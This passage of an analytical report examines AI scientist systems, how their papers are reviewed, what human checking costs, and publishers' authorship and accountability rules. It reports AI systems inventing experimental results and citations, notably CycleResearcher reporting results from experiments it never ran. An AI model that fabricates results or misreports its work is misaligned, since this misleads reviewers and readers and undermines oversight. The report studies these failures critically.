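| PaperOrchestra | 84% | 81% | 48% | 22% |
| Single call to a language model | 71% | 72% | 33% | 4% |
| Template-free AI Scientist | 70% | 64% | 22% | 11% |

Song and colleagues emphasise the acceptance rates of 84% and 81% that PaperOrchestra received from one reviewer, which they describe as close to the human rates. With the other reviewer, PaperOrchestra trails the human authors by 23 percentage points on the CVPR papers and 41 on the ICLR papers. Both reviewers rank it ahead of the other AI writers and behind the human authors, so that ranking is fairly secure, but the acceptance rates are not.

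Three of PaperOrchestra's four authors also helped to build ScholarPeer. That is a reason for caution, though there is no sign that ScholarPeer favours their system, since it scored papers from rival systems generously too. It also ranks human-written papers slightly better than The AI Scientist's reviewer does. In Goyal and colleagues' test on about 1,800 ICLR submissions, ScholarPeer's scores had a correlation of 0.43 with human rankings (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match), compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for versions of The AI Scientist's reviewer.

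But a reviewer that ranks papers well can still accept too many or too few. Adding two points to every paper's score would leave the correlation unchanged while raising the acceptance rate sharply. Goyal and colleagues say their main aim was useful criticism rather than predicting decisions, so they didn't design ScholarPeer to provide a simulated acceptance rate. They also found that The AI Scientist's reviewer was occasionally better than ScholarPeer at noticing contradictions within a paper, such as mathematically impossible ratios of probabilities. Noticing such contradictions may matter more for judging reliability than knowing the literature.

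All four versions of each paper in the benchmark also describe the same research, so comparing their soundness scores can show how the write-up affects the score. The AI Scientist's reviewer gave the original ICLR papers an average of 2.76 out of 4 for soundness, and the versions written in a single model call an average of 1.76. The underlying experiments were equally sound, though some of the drop may be deserved because the AI writers could have misreported the method or left out details a reader needs.

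Scores can also rise without new experiments. When PaperOrchestra revised papers in response to AgentReview's feedback, that reviewer's simulated acceptance rate rose by 19 points for CVPR and 22 for ICLR. Song and colleagues attribute the gains to clearer writing and presentation, which are useful but don't make the evidence stronger.

Song and colleagues checked two of their AI judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5, against 11 human researchers, but they did not check the two reviewers in the table. Both the AI judges and the researchers compared two manuscripts side by side. For whole papers, the correlation with human judgement was reasonably good, at 0.57 for Gemini and 0.65 for GPT-5. For literature reviews, it was only 0.09 and 0.28.

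The two models' scores agreed with each other (0.74 for whole papers and 0.57 for literature reviews) much more than either model's scores agreed with people's. After reading examples, Song and colleagues concluded that the models give higher scores to visible structure, such as paragraphs that move from a problem to a gap to a solution. The researchers preferred dense factual writing that flowed more naturally, which the models sometimes marked down.

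### When the models agree

That shared preference is a problem for studies that use agreement among models as evidence that their scores are right. In *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 score 75 generated papers from 1 to 5. FARS produced 15 of the papers. The other 60 came from running four systems on 15 of FARS's research proposals: both forms of The AI Scientist, data-to-paper, and CycleResearcher, which writes papers and revises them using automated reviews.

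Gemini's and Claude's rankings correlated at 0.907, which Ravideshik and Kejriwal present as validating automated evaluation. GPT-5.4's rankings correlated with each of theirs at only about 0.32. No human scored the papers, so the study cannot establish which model, if any, was right.

Nearly all the agreement behind the 0.907 comes from separating FARS from the other four systems. Claude gave the lowest possible score to all 60 papers from those systems, and Gemini gave it to 59. Both gave the FARS papers an average of 2.47. Among the 15 FARS papers, where the reviewers had to distinguish better work from worse, the correlation calculated from the published scores is about 0.17. Fifteen papers are too few for a precise figure, but there is little sign that the two models could agree on which FARS papers to trust.

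The FARS papers may well have been better, but the comparison was uneven. FARS worked on proposals it had written, while the other systems ran on GPT-4o, by then an old model. For each version of The AI Scientist, a language model also combined papers on three different ideas into one, which could easily have made the merged paper incoherent.

Agreement between reviewers shows that they respond to something in common. It is evidence of validity, meaning that the score measures what it is meant to measure, only if they are responding to the quality of the research. Two models reviewing the film-review paper would probably both mistake it for competent work, for the same reason.

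### Ten accepted papers read by people

A better test is to have people examine the papers that automated reviewers accept. *MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) turned eight outstanding papers from ICML 2025 into research specifications and gave them to six systems, most of them running on GPT-4o or o3-mini. The 48 attempts produced 45 manuscripts. Eight were too short to review, and three automated reviewers from a conference for AI scientists judged the other 37.

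The automated process accepted ten papers, including five from Agent Laboratory and none from the template-free AI Scientist. Each accepted paper then went to three human reviewers with machine learning research experience, and the average human rating for every system fell between borderline reject and reject. AI-Researcher's only accepted paper got a strong reject from all three. Reviewers of that system's work complained that its experiments section still had blank placeholders instead of the names of datasets and measures.

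Gaddipati and colleagues report fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of cases, but describe this figure sometimes as a share of accepted papers and sometimes as a share of evaluations. It most likely means that about 59% of the individual human reviews reported such claims, since a share of ten papers would have to be a multiple of 10%.

The reviewers knew that every paper came from an AI system, which may have made them stricter. They also read only the papers that the automated process had accepted, so the study does not measure how many good papers it rejected. The correlation between human and automated overall ratings was 0.29, but with ten papers the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8. Agreement was higher on soundness (0.77) and on the importance of the contribution (0.84). Gaddipati and colleagues conclude that automated review may be adequate for rough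 filtering but cannot replace expert judgement. Their view of rough filtering seems generous, because the automated process accepted a paper with an unfilled results section.

Human reviewers can also miss invented results, as easily as a language model can, when they read a fluent paper without its code. CycleResearcher ran no experiments in this test, so any experimental results it reported as its own must have been invented. Yet human reviewers noted fabricated or unsupported claims in only 33% of their evaluations of its papers, the lowest rate among the four systems whose papers they reviewed, and they rated its papers slightly better than the others. Gaddipati and colleagues did not rerun any experiments, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

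### Carl and Zochi

Companies often cite acceptance by human reviewers as proof that their systems can do research alone. Besides The AI Scientist's workshop paper, the best-known examples are papers by Autoscience's Carl and Intology's Zochi.

Autoscience announced in March 2025 that Carl's work had passed peer review for the Tiny Papers track at ICLR. The company says its staff told Carl at certain points whether to continue or stop, and copied text by hand between models that software could not yet call directly. They also checked the citations and formatting. For the first paper, they helped write the related work section and polished the language.

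Intology's Zochi had papers accepted at ICLR workshops in 2025. Later that year it had one accepted at the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, which is much harder to get into. That paper was about getting chatbots to break their safety rules over several turns of conversation. Intology describes the human contribution as making figures, formatting citations and making small corrections.

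Some of this help bears directly on reliability. Citations are among the things that AI scientist systems most often get wrong, and Carl's reviewers saw them only after people had checked them. Stopping an unpromising project is also a research decision, which the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test made badly. Reviewers judge the finished paper, regardless of who did the work. To credit an acceptance to autonomy, someone would have to submit papers from the same system without the help and report how many papers the company had produced and held back. Outsiders cannot run that test on Zochi because its code is not public, which is also why Gaddipati and colleagues left it out of their benchmark.

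At Agents4Science, submissions whose authors declared that AI did 95% or more of the work at every stage made up 23.3% of the total but only 14.9% of accepted papers, according to Bianchi and colleagues. Their acceptance rate was therefore about 12%, compared with about 21% for the rest. The comparison is rough, and only about seven of the accepted papers were in the most automated group.

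## What does human checking cost, and can it keep up?

People at Autoscience checked the citations and formatting of Carl's paper before it went to reviewers. Developers who quote a price for a generated paper usually count only the cost of running the software, not this kind of work. Judging whether the paper is cheap also requires knowing how long people spent on it and how many papers they discarded for each one they could trust.

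### What the quoted prices cover

The published figures cover very different amounts of work. The narrowest in scope is for AIssistant. Gaddipati, Keya and colleagues (2025) describe it in *AISSISTANT* as a tool for writing literature reviews and perspective papers (articles that argue for a view of where a field should go).

| System | Date | Reported cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, template-based | 2024 | $10–15 per paper | Idea to finished paper, without human time |
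| The AI Scientist, tested by Beel and colleagues | February 2025 | $6 and about 3.5 hours of human work per paper | Model fees, preparing the template, choosing ideas, reviewing output |
| AIssistant | September 2025 | Up to $0.90 per paper | Model fees for review and perspective papers |
| PaperOrchestra | April 2026 | About 40 minutes per paper | Writing only |
| AutoResearchClaw | May 2026 | $3–15 per run | Model fees, whether or not the run yields a paper |

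Only Beel and colleagues counted human hours. They spent 15 hours writing the template program in the format the system requires, and about 10 more thinking of sample ideas, reviewing the output and refining results. The total was about 25 hours for seven papers, mostly an undergraduate's time, not counting five hours of installation. A second batch from the same template would have needed less work.

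An undergraduate would need an estimated 20 to 40 hours to write a paper of similar quality, and an experienced researcher 10 to 20. The seven papers took 25 hours in total, which makes the system 3 to 11 times faster. But four of them contained wrong or invented numbers. If only the other three count, each took more than eight hours, which is not far below the estimate for an experienced researcher. Even those three had poor sections on related work, as did the other four.

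AutoResearchClaw's price is per run, but 13 of the 70 runs in Liu and colleagues' comparison of modes produced no valid paper. At that failure rate, a valid paper would cost about $4 to $18. The comparison used a script for the human input, so it doesn't measure a supervisor's time.

PaperOrchestra took an average of 40 minutes and made 60 to 70 calls to language models per paper, while a single call that wrote the whole paper took 3.3 minutes. Song and colleagues timed PaperOrchestra on ten papers and dropped the fastest and slowest before averaging. The 40 minutes do not include the time users need to compare the draft with their experimental log, a check that protects them from misreported results.

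The most attractive claim about human time is that AIssistant saves 65.7% of it, according to a user survey. People's impressions of time saved can be wrong, as they were among the ChatGPT users in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment. AIssistant's users also rated it only 2.4 out of 5 for preventing errors and 2.6 for control. Its review papers averaged 2.2 out of 6 and its perspective papers 2.3, even though two researchers with PhD-level expertise had chosen among its outputs and corrected the drafts. Most conferences would reject papers with these scores, so the time saved is of little value.

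### The price of a reliable paper

A more useful figure than the price of a paper is the price of one that survives a proper check:

cost per reliable paper = (production cost + checking cost) / share of papers that survive checking

Suppose producing a paper costs $15, the top of the range for both the template-based AI Scientist and AutoResearchClaw. The other inputs are assumptions: a researcher whose time costs $50 an hour spends six hours checking each paper, including its code and logs; every run yields a paper; and the check is always right. Each paper then costs $315, of which $300 is for checking. If one paper in five passes the check, each reliable paper costs $1,575.

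Suppose a person also intervenes six times during the run, as in AutoResearchClaw's co-pilot mode, and takes 20 minutes each time. This adds $100 per paper, for a total of $415. The interventions pay for themselves if they multiply the surviving share by at least 415/315, or about 1.32. Approving all 23 stages at 20 minutes each would instead add about $383, and the share would have to rise by a factor of 2.2.

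| Share that survives without intervention | Cost per reliable paper | Share needed to justify 6 interventions | Share needed to justify 23 interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3,150 | 13% | 22% |
| 20% | $1,575 | 26% | 44% |
| 40% | $788 | 53% | 89% |
| 60% | $525 | 79% | Impossible |
| 80% | $394 | Impossible | Impossible |

A few interventions are easy to justify when most papers fail, because each failure wastes six hours of checking. Once about 76% of papers pass checking without intervention, no improvement in that rate could save enough to cover the extra $100. The last column makes step-by-step approval look too expensive, because many routine approvals would take less than 20 minutes.

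In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the number of accepted papers rose from two in ten without human input to seven in ten in co-pilot mode. Nobody spent six hours with the code before scoring these papers, so the true gain could be much smaller. If the accepted papers would also have passed such a check, the interventions were worth several times the effort they took.

Intervention looks even more worthwhile for expensive systems. ScientistTwo cost about $3,765 per paper, or $4,065 with the same check. Adding $100 for intervention raises that by only 2.5%, so an increase in the surviving share from 40% to 41% would cover it. Developers who spend heavily on computing have little financial reason to save two hours of a researcher's time, though they may still object to the delay.

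Someone who has followed a run may need less than six hours to check the result, in which case the interventions would add less total work than they seem to. But that person has already approved the plan and the analysis, and may be slower than an outsider to notice their flaws.

The assumption that the check is always right matters most. Suppose 20 of 100 papers are sound and the checker passes all of those, but catches only half of the 80 unsound ones. Sixty papers pass, of which only a third are sound, and the cost per accepted paper falls from $1,575 to $525. A careless check makes generated research look cheaper, so anyone who quotes a cost per accepted paper should also say how the papers were checked.

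### More papers than people can read

Paying for checks works only if there are enough qualified people to hire, and a fast system can quickly produce more papers than they can check. FARS wrote more than 166 papers in about 17 days. At six hours each, checking them would take one person about 25 working weeks. At the same pace, FARS would produce about 3,500 papers a year.

Peer review was already under strain. Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to the conference's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The chairs discuss how this growth affects recruiting reviewers and keeping decisions consistent. Zhu and Wu report 30,709 submissions for 2026, a rise of 42% in one year. If each paper gets three reviews, the extra submissions alone require more than 27,000 reviews.

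Zhu and Wu also report that the preprint server arXiv received a record 40,363 submissions in one month. In 2026 it tightened its moderation and limited how many papers an author may submit each month. They link these measures to a surge of low-quality automated preprints. Their 2026 figures are second-hand, so they warrant more caution than those NeurIPS published itself.

AI scientist systems cannot explain the whole rise in submissions. Some of it came before Sakana AI released the first version of The AI Scientist in 2024, and machine learning has attracted many more researchers and much more money since 2020. Researchers also use chatbots to write up their own experiments faster, which adds submissions without any automated research. The jump in 2026 is what one would expect if papers had become easier to produce, but submission totals cannot show how much each cause contributed or whether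 people or AI systems did the experiments.

The future risk is easier to establish than the cause of the past rise. Yamada and colleagues list overwhelming peer review among the dangers of their own work. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge "submission flooding", but argue that a cost of $3–15 per run keeps large-scale misuse "resource-constrained". That seems too optimistic. Many laboratories could afford the $3,000–15,000 that a thousand runs would cost, and submitters would not have to pay for the reviewing.

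A limit on submissions per author addresses this imbalance by rationing reviewers' time, and it doesn't require anyone to decide whether a machine wrote a paper. It doesn't improve the quality of papers submitted within the limit, and it could hold back a productive laboratory whose papers are all sound. A group could also get around the limit by dividing its papers among more authors.

Conferences could instead have software do the first reading. Beel and colleagues tested the reviewer built into the template-based AI Scientist on ten human papers, five that conferences had accepted and five they had rejected. It rejected nine, including at least four of the accepted papers. It also rejected all seven of the system's own papers, but without identifying their most serious faults. The sample was small and the reviewer ran on GPT-4o, an old model, so the results are a poor guide to current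 automated reviewers. They do show that a strict reviewer can reject bad papers without finding what is wrong with them.

### Do people approve what they are shown?

Having enough reviewers would not help if they approved whatever the system produced. A supervisor may approve a fluent analysis after a glance if they have no obvious reason to doubt it and want the run to continue. Psychologists call this automation bias. It is a serious objection to human-in-the-loop systems because a record of approvals does not show how carefully the person read.

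Liu and colleagues list over-reliance on automated judgments as a risk of their system, but their scripted comparison of modes could not measure that risk. They leave tests with live researchers to future work.

The best-known evidence comes from outside research automation. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI, published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were mainly in tasks where people had to make a decision, and the combination did better in tasks that involved creating something. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

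The AI in those experiments is now old, and most of the tasks were much smaller than supervising a research project. But the results are still a reason for caution about checkpoints, because approving a hypothesis or an analysis is a decision, the kind of task where human-AI combinations did badly. The results also suggest that a checkpoint that helps today could become harmful once the system is better than its supervisor at that step.

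Brodeur and colleagues' experiment is newer and closer to the work of checking a paper, but it did not establish whether over-reliance was why teams with ChatGPT found fewer major errors. Neither study tested people supervising an AI scientist system, so the size of the problem there is unknown.

In the worked example, a few checkpoints could be worthwhile even with some over-reliance. Suppose that six careful interventions would raise the surviving share from 20% to 40%. They break even at about 26%, so they are worthwhile if the supervisor achieves at least about a third of the possible improvement. A supervisor who approves everything achieves none of it but still costs $100 per paper, or less if the approvals are quick.

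Research groups could measure how well supervisors catch faults by planting known ones in some of the plans and analyses they review, then counting how many get through. Luo and colleagues inserted faults in a similar way to test their AI auditor. The count would show whether a supervisor's approval is any evidence that the work is sound. Supervisors might also stay more alert if they knew that some faults were planted.

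### Choosing which papers to read

When people can't check every paper, they have to choose which ones to check. AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC), the tool used to make Pal and Mueller's maps of the FARS papers, is meant to help them choose. It displays the whole collection of finished papers and their automated reviews in linked charts.

A user would start with the spread of review scores, then look at which criticisms recur and which often appear together. Other charts show whether a weakness is becoming more or less common and which research areas score worst. In the FARS papers, for example, complaints about missing detail in the methods became rarer, while those about testing on only one task or dataset became more common. Someone running the system could use these patterns to change its instructions, which might prevent many faulty papers instead of catching them one at a time.

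The last chart is for picking individual papers. It plots each one by its novelty and its "impact", which is its automated review score. To calculate novelty, the tool divides 1 by the number of times each of the paper's keywords occurs in the collection, then averages the results. A paper whose three keywords occur once, twice and ten times scores (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.53. If they occurred 10, 20 and 50 times, it would score about 0.06.

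This score measures how unusual a paper's vocabulary is within one collection. A familiar method under an odd name would score highly, even if hundreds of human papers had already covered it. The chart is divided at the median of each measure, so half the papers count as high-impact however bad the collection is. Pal and Mueller suggest that experts look first at papers high on both measures, and that unusual papers with weak reviews be flagged for verification.

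The more serious limitation for reliability is that AIMC has no access to the code or the logs. A paper like the invented film-review study, with accurate figures and an experiment that tested nothing, could get a good review and never look doubtful. Pal and Mueller recognise that errors in the papers and in the AI reviews may compound, and propose adding experiment logs and records of the system's runs in later versions.

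A tool that did find doubtful papers would save a lot of money. In the worked example, where one paper in five is sound, suppose free software discarded half of the unsound papers and none of the sound ones. People would then check 60 of every 100 papers, and the cost of a reliable paper would fall from $1,575 to $975, with no loss of quality.

It is not known whether AIMC comes close to this. Pal and Mueller demonstrated it themselves on 103 papers from one system, and they say domain experts have not yet formally evaluated it. A fair trial would plant known faults in a set of papers, give two groups of reviewers the same number of hours, one with the tool and one without, and compare how many faults each group found.

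## Who answers for errors in a generated paper?

Some faulty papers will get past both software and people. Suppose a journal publishes the invented film-review study, and a reader later finds the line of code that shuffled the reviews. The complaint goes to the named author. Somebody then has to work out whether the shuffling ruined the experiment and correct the record. If the journal decides the paper was prepared carelessly, somebody also has to bear the penalty, such as a retraction or a ban on further submissions.

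In ordinary research, the people who sign a paper and accept the blame for its errors can usually explain how the experiment worked. When an AI scientist system generates the paper, the person who takes responsibility for it may not be able to do so.

### The rules on authorship

Publishers broadly agree that an AI system cannot be an author. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals on misconduct, took this position in February 2023. It reasons that AI tools cannot take responsibility for a paper and, because they are not legal entities, cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements (COPE, 2023). The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has the same rule, and in January 2026 it announced a new section on AI in its recommendations (ICMJE, 2026).

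ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets four conditions, all of which an author must meet:

1. They made a substantial contribution to the idea or design, or to gathering, analysing or interpreting the data.
2. They drafted the paper or reviewed it critically.
3. They approved the final version.
4. They agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, so that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

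The preprint server arXiv also bars AI systems from the author list. It holds each person who signs a paper fully responsible for its contents, however they were produced.

The table below compares the main rules for authors. The entries on sanctions draw partly on news reports: Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, CERN Courier (2026) about arXiv, and The Decoder's *over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top ai conference* about NeurIPS.

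| Body | What authors must disclose | Who is responsible | Possible sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE, January 2026 | Which AI tool they used and for what, in the cover letter and the paper | The human authors | Correction, or in some cases a finding of misconduct |
| COPE, 2023 position and 2025 retraction guidelines | Which tool they used and how, in the methods section | The human authors | Retraction for undisclosed AI involvement |
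| arXiv, 2026 | Significant use of text-generating AI | Every author who consented to the submission | One-year suspension for unchecked AI output |
| ICLR 2026 | Any use of a language model | The authors | Rejection without review for extensive undisclosed use |
| NeurIPS 2025, main conference | Use that is an important, original or non-standard part of the method | The authors | Rejection or retraction for invented citations |
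| NeurIPS 2026, position papers | How they used AI, if at all | The authors | Rejection without review |

ICLR's rule against extensive use of language models applies only when authors have not disclosed it, which gives them a reason to be honest. In 2025, NeurIPS left more to authors' judgement. They did not have to mention spell checkers or programming aids used for editing, but they had to describe a language model that was an important part of the method. This would surely include an AI scientist system that designed the experiment.

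The NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a view, has a stricter rule. It allows AI in the research but requires people to write most of the text, with AI limited to copy-editing and similar small changes. A position paper that PaperOrchestra wrote from a researcher's notes would break this rule, but one that a person wrote about experiments run by agents might not. The rule makes sense for papers whose main contribution is an argument, but it would be odd for experimental papers, whose most serious faults are often in the code.

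ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* forbids authors to cite AI-generated material as a primary source. The rule makes sense for a chatbot's answer, but taken literally, it would also cover a fully generated paper that reported real experiments.

### Who qualifies as an author?

A person who gives a system a broad theme and later submits its paper can critically review the draft, approve the final version and agree to be accountable for it. But the system proposed the idea, designed the experiment and interpreted the results, so the person may not meet ICMJE's first condition. ICMJE does not consider general supervision of a research group sufficient for authorship, and supplying a theme seems a smaller contribution. On a strict reading, some fully automated papers would therefore have no eligible author.

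ICMJE wrote its conditions for medical journals, and machine learning conferences do not have to follow them. Still, the problem shows how much the usual idea of authorship depends on the author having done some of the research.

Automated writing creates much less difficulty. Researchers who use PaperOrchestra have designed and run the experiments themselves, so they only need to review the draft properly to meet the other conditions. Song and colleagues hold these researchers fully accountable for the paper, which is reasonable because the researchers can explain the work and correct the text against their own log.

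A supervisor in co-pilot mode would probably qualify too, having helped choose the hypotheses and reviewed the design, analysis and draft. They could explain why the study used certain comparison methods, but perhaps not what the training code did. ICMJE expects authors to know which co-author is responsible for each part of the work, and such a paper may have no co-author responsible for the code.

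ICMJE also expects the corresponding author to be available after publication to answer criticism and cooperate with requests for data. Someone who submitted a fully automated paper could still do this if they had kept the code and logs and knew the field well enough to understand them. Without those records, they could do little more than apologise or withdraw the paper.

Anyone who agrees to be named as an author can be penalized for the paper. arXiv typically holds all co-authors jointly responsible if they agreed to the submission. According to CERN Courier, when a paper comes from a collaboration of thousands of people, arXiv asks the collaboration to identify and discipline whoever posted it without clearance, and arXiv may also suspend that person.

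When an author has published a fraudulent paper, ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct* advises editors not to assume that the author's earlier work is valid. Editors may ask the author's institution to vouch for that work, or they may retract it. This caution makes particular sense for generated papers, even when nobody intended fraud, because a fault in the software could affect every paper it has produced.

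### Invented references under human names

GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, has found invented references in papers at two leading conferences. According to The Decoder, it found more than 100 in NeurIPS papers that had already passed peer review. In December 2025 it had reported more than 50 in papers under review for ICLR 2026. AI Productivity, a less authoritative source, reports that GPTZero scanned 300 ICLR papers and that human reviewers had given some of the affected papers 8 out of 10.

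Many of these references blend or paraphrase details of real publications. Others list made-up authors, web addresses or DOIs. They look right until someone tries to find the source. Alex Cui of GPTZero told The Decoder that wrong citations existed before AI but have become more frequent, though he gave no figures for the increase.

The counts are of invented references rather than papers, and one careless paper can contain several. They cannot give an error rate for either conference unless GPTZero chose its papers at random, and the company benefits commercially from finding a problem. But others can easily confirm that a reference is invented, so these counts are more trustworthy than an estimate of how much text a machine wrote.

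All these papers had human authors, who were responsible for the contents under the conferences' rules. Looking up a reference is one of the easiest checks an author can make, but for these papers either nobody did it or nobody acted on the result. A person's name on a paper is therefore weak evidence that anyone has checked it.

The Agents4Science organisers flagged 56% of submissions for possibly invented references. They and GPTZero used different methods, so comparing that figure with these counts cannot show whether human authors are more careful.

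Both NeurIPS and ICLR treat invented citations as grounds for rejection or retraction, but researchers disagree about how serious these errors are. The blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) mocks the view that they are "not necessarily a big deal". One commenter on the post would reject any paper with such errors outright, but might allow non-native English speakers to use AI if they check the text carefully. An invented reference is a good reason to doubt the rest of a paper, because authors who did not check their references may not have checked the code either. It doesn't prove that the results are wrong, since the experiment may be unaffected.

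The most severe of these penalties is suspension from arXiv. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier that a suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". Examples include references to nonexistent papers and a leftover instruction from the model to fill in the real numbers. After the suspension, some authors must submit already peer-reviewed work, typically three times, before arXiv lifts all restrictions.

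A penalty deters people only if they expect to get caught. Suppose an unchecked generated paper has a 20% chance of containing an invented reference, and arXiv catches a quarter of those that do. Someone who posts one unchecked paper then has a 5% chance of suspension, which they may be willing to risk, but the chance rises to about 40% if they post ten. Under these hypothetical figures, the rule would most discourage people who post generated papers in bulk.

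In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), research integrity experts welcome the ban but warn that policing it at scale may be impossible. arXiv uses a detection program and complaints from readers to find violations. Sigurðsson says the main difficulty is testing and deploying new tools, because they soon go out of date as AI changes and users adapt.

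The penalty also targets the faults that software can remove most easily. arXiv is much less likely to penalize an author whose system looks up every reference, as Liu and colleagues' system does, even if nobody has read the experiment's code. The film-review paper would avoid the penalty because its six references are real.

Some penalties do not depend on whether a paper is sound. ICML allows some reviewers to use language models and forbids others, and its *LLM Policy* makes all reviewers fully responsible for their reviews, whichever tools they use. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because 398 people whose reviewing duties were tied to those papers had broken rules they had agreed to. These rejections may protect peer review, but they do not show that the rejected papers were bad or that the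 remaining ones were good.

### Does accountability require human control?

The usual argument against listing an AI system as an author is that authors must be accountable for what they write, as Kaebnick, Rasmussen and colleagues explain in a statement by editors of ethics journals. With one more premise, it becomes an argument against full automation:

1. Someone must be accountable for every published paper.
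2. An AI system cannot be accountable.
3. So a person must be.
4. A person can be accountable only for work they controlled.
5. So people must control the research.

The authorship rules support the first three steps, but the fourth is doubtful because scientists often accept responsibility for work they did not direct. A statistician who signs a medical paper agrees to be accountable for colleagues' laboratory work, and arXiv would hold that statistician responsible for a reference someone else invented.

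Control does not guarantee understanding either. A supervisor in co-pilot mode could approve the film-review study at every checkpoint and still be unable to explain why the two accuracies were so close.

The Sakana team did little to steer its arithmetic paper but read the code afterwards. The team could probably answer a reader's questions about that paper better than many supervisors could about a run they had approved stage by stage.

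A defender of the fourth premise could reply that people learn how a study works by steering it. This is partly true, since a researcher who designed an experiment is more likely to notice when the code does something else. But people still decide whether to release a generated paper, and someone who publishes it without checking has chosen to risk errors. The defender therefore can't excuse them by arguing that it is unfair to punish someone for a mistake they had no chance to prevent.

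To be accountable for a generated paper, a person seems to need control over whether it is released, and the time, knowledge and records to investigate complaints. Accountability doesn't require a person to choose the hypothesis, though doing so may improve the quality of the research.

Even this weaker requirement is hard to meet at high volume. One person could formally accept the blame for every FARS paper, but could not have read them carefully as fast as FARS wrote them. A cap on submissions helps because authors have to choose which papers to submit, which gives them a reason to check the papers first.

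Journals may also be able to act when nobody can explain a paper. According to Retraction Watch, COPE's guidelines recommend retraction when there are "serious concerns about accountability for the research". The guidelines are largely a response to paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent papers. An editor could reasonably apply the same standard to a generated paper whose author cannot answer basic questions about the experiment, although it is debatable whether COPE's wording covers this case.

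### Naming the AI system openly

Agents4Science took the opposite approach. It required AI first authors, and teams declared who did what. The case for this policy is that banning AI authors does not stop people from automating their research, and may encourage them to exaggerate their own part in it. If they declare the AI's role, others can study what it did. Bianchi and colleagues could compare acceptance rates for more and less automated papers only because the teams had made these declarations.

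Disclosing AI authorship would also address inflated research credentials, which Yamada and colleagues list among the dangers of automated paper writing. A person who signs dozens of generated papers could appear more productive than a colleague who spent a year on one experiment. Yamada and colleagues withdrew their own accepted workshop paper partly because the scientific community had not yet set clear standards for disclosing generated papers.

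A conference for AI-led research gives teams a reason to understate human help, while a ban on AI authors gives them a reason to overstate it. Most of the benefit for research comes from declaring what the people and the AI system each did, which does not require naming the system as an author. A journal could name as authors only people who accept responsibility for the paper, and record the system's contribution separately in a searchable form. Readers who found an error would then know whom to contact, and hiring committees could see how much of the work a candidate had done.

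### What authors should disclose

ICMJE already asks authors to disclose AI help with writing in the acknowledgments, and the use of AI to collect data, analyse it or make figures in the methods. Readers of the film-review paper would learn from these disclosures that an AI system had run the experiment and written the text, but not whether a person had checked either.

A stage-by-stage declaration could add that a person had approved the plan and the analysis but nobody had read the training code. This would give a careful reader a good idea of where to look, though it would not reveal the shuffling.

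Some journals publish a list of what each human author contributed. ICMJE encourages this practice but acknowledges that such lists do not settle how much work, or what quality of work, should qualify someone as an author. Declarations about AI have a similar weakness, because "a person reviewed the analysis" could mean that someone spent an afternoon reading the logs or only glanced at a plot.

Percentages are even less informative. If an AI system did 95% of the work, the remaining 5% could have been choosing the research question or correcting the punctuation. A record of which decisions a person made and which files they read would be more useful.

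The declarations at Agents4Science also don't cover selection and release. A team that generated 24 drafts and submitted the best one could truthfully declare that AI did all the writing. Authors should also report how many ideas, experiments and drafts the system produced and how they chose among them. Yamada and colleagues published these numbers for their workshop papers, so reporting them is practical.

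All these declarations depend on the authors' memory and honesty. Luo and colleagues recommend releasing the logs and code so that readers can check them, and their AI auditor detected faults better when it had these files. The released files for the film-review study would contain the line that shuffled the data, but someone would still have to find it, and reviewers rarely have time to search a whole program.

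A declaration would shorten that search by identifying the stages nobody had checked, so it makes sense to require it alongside the files. Some projects cannot publish everything, for example because their logs contain patients' records. For those projects, a journal could publish the declaration and have a reviewer inspect the files in confidence.
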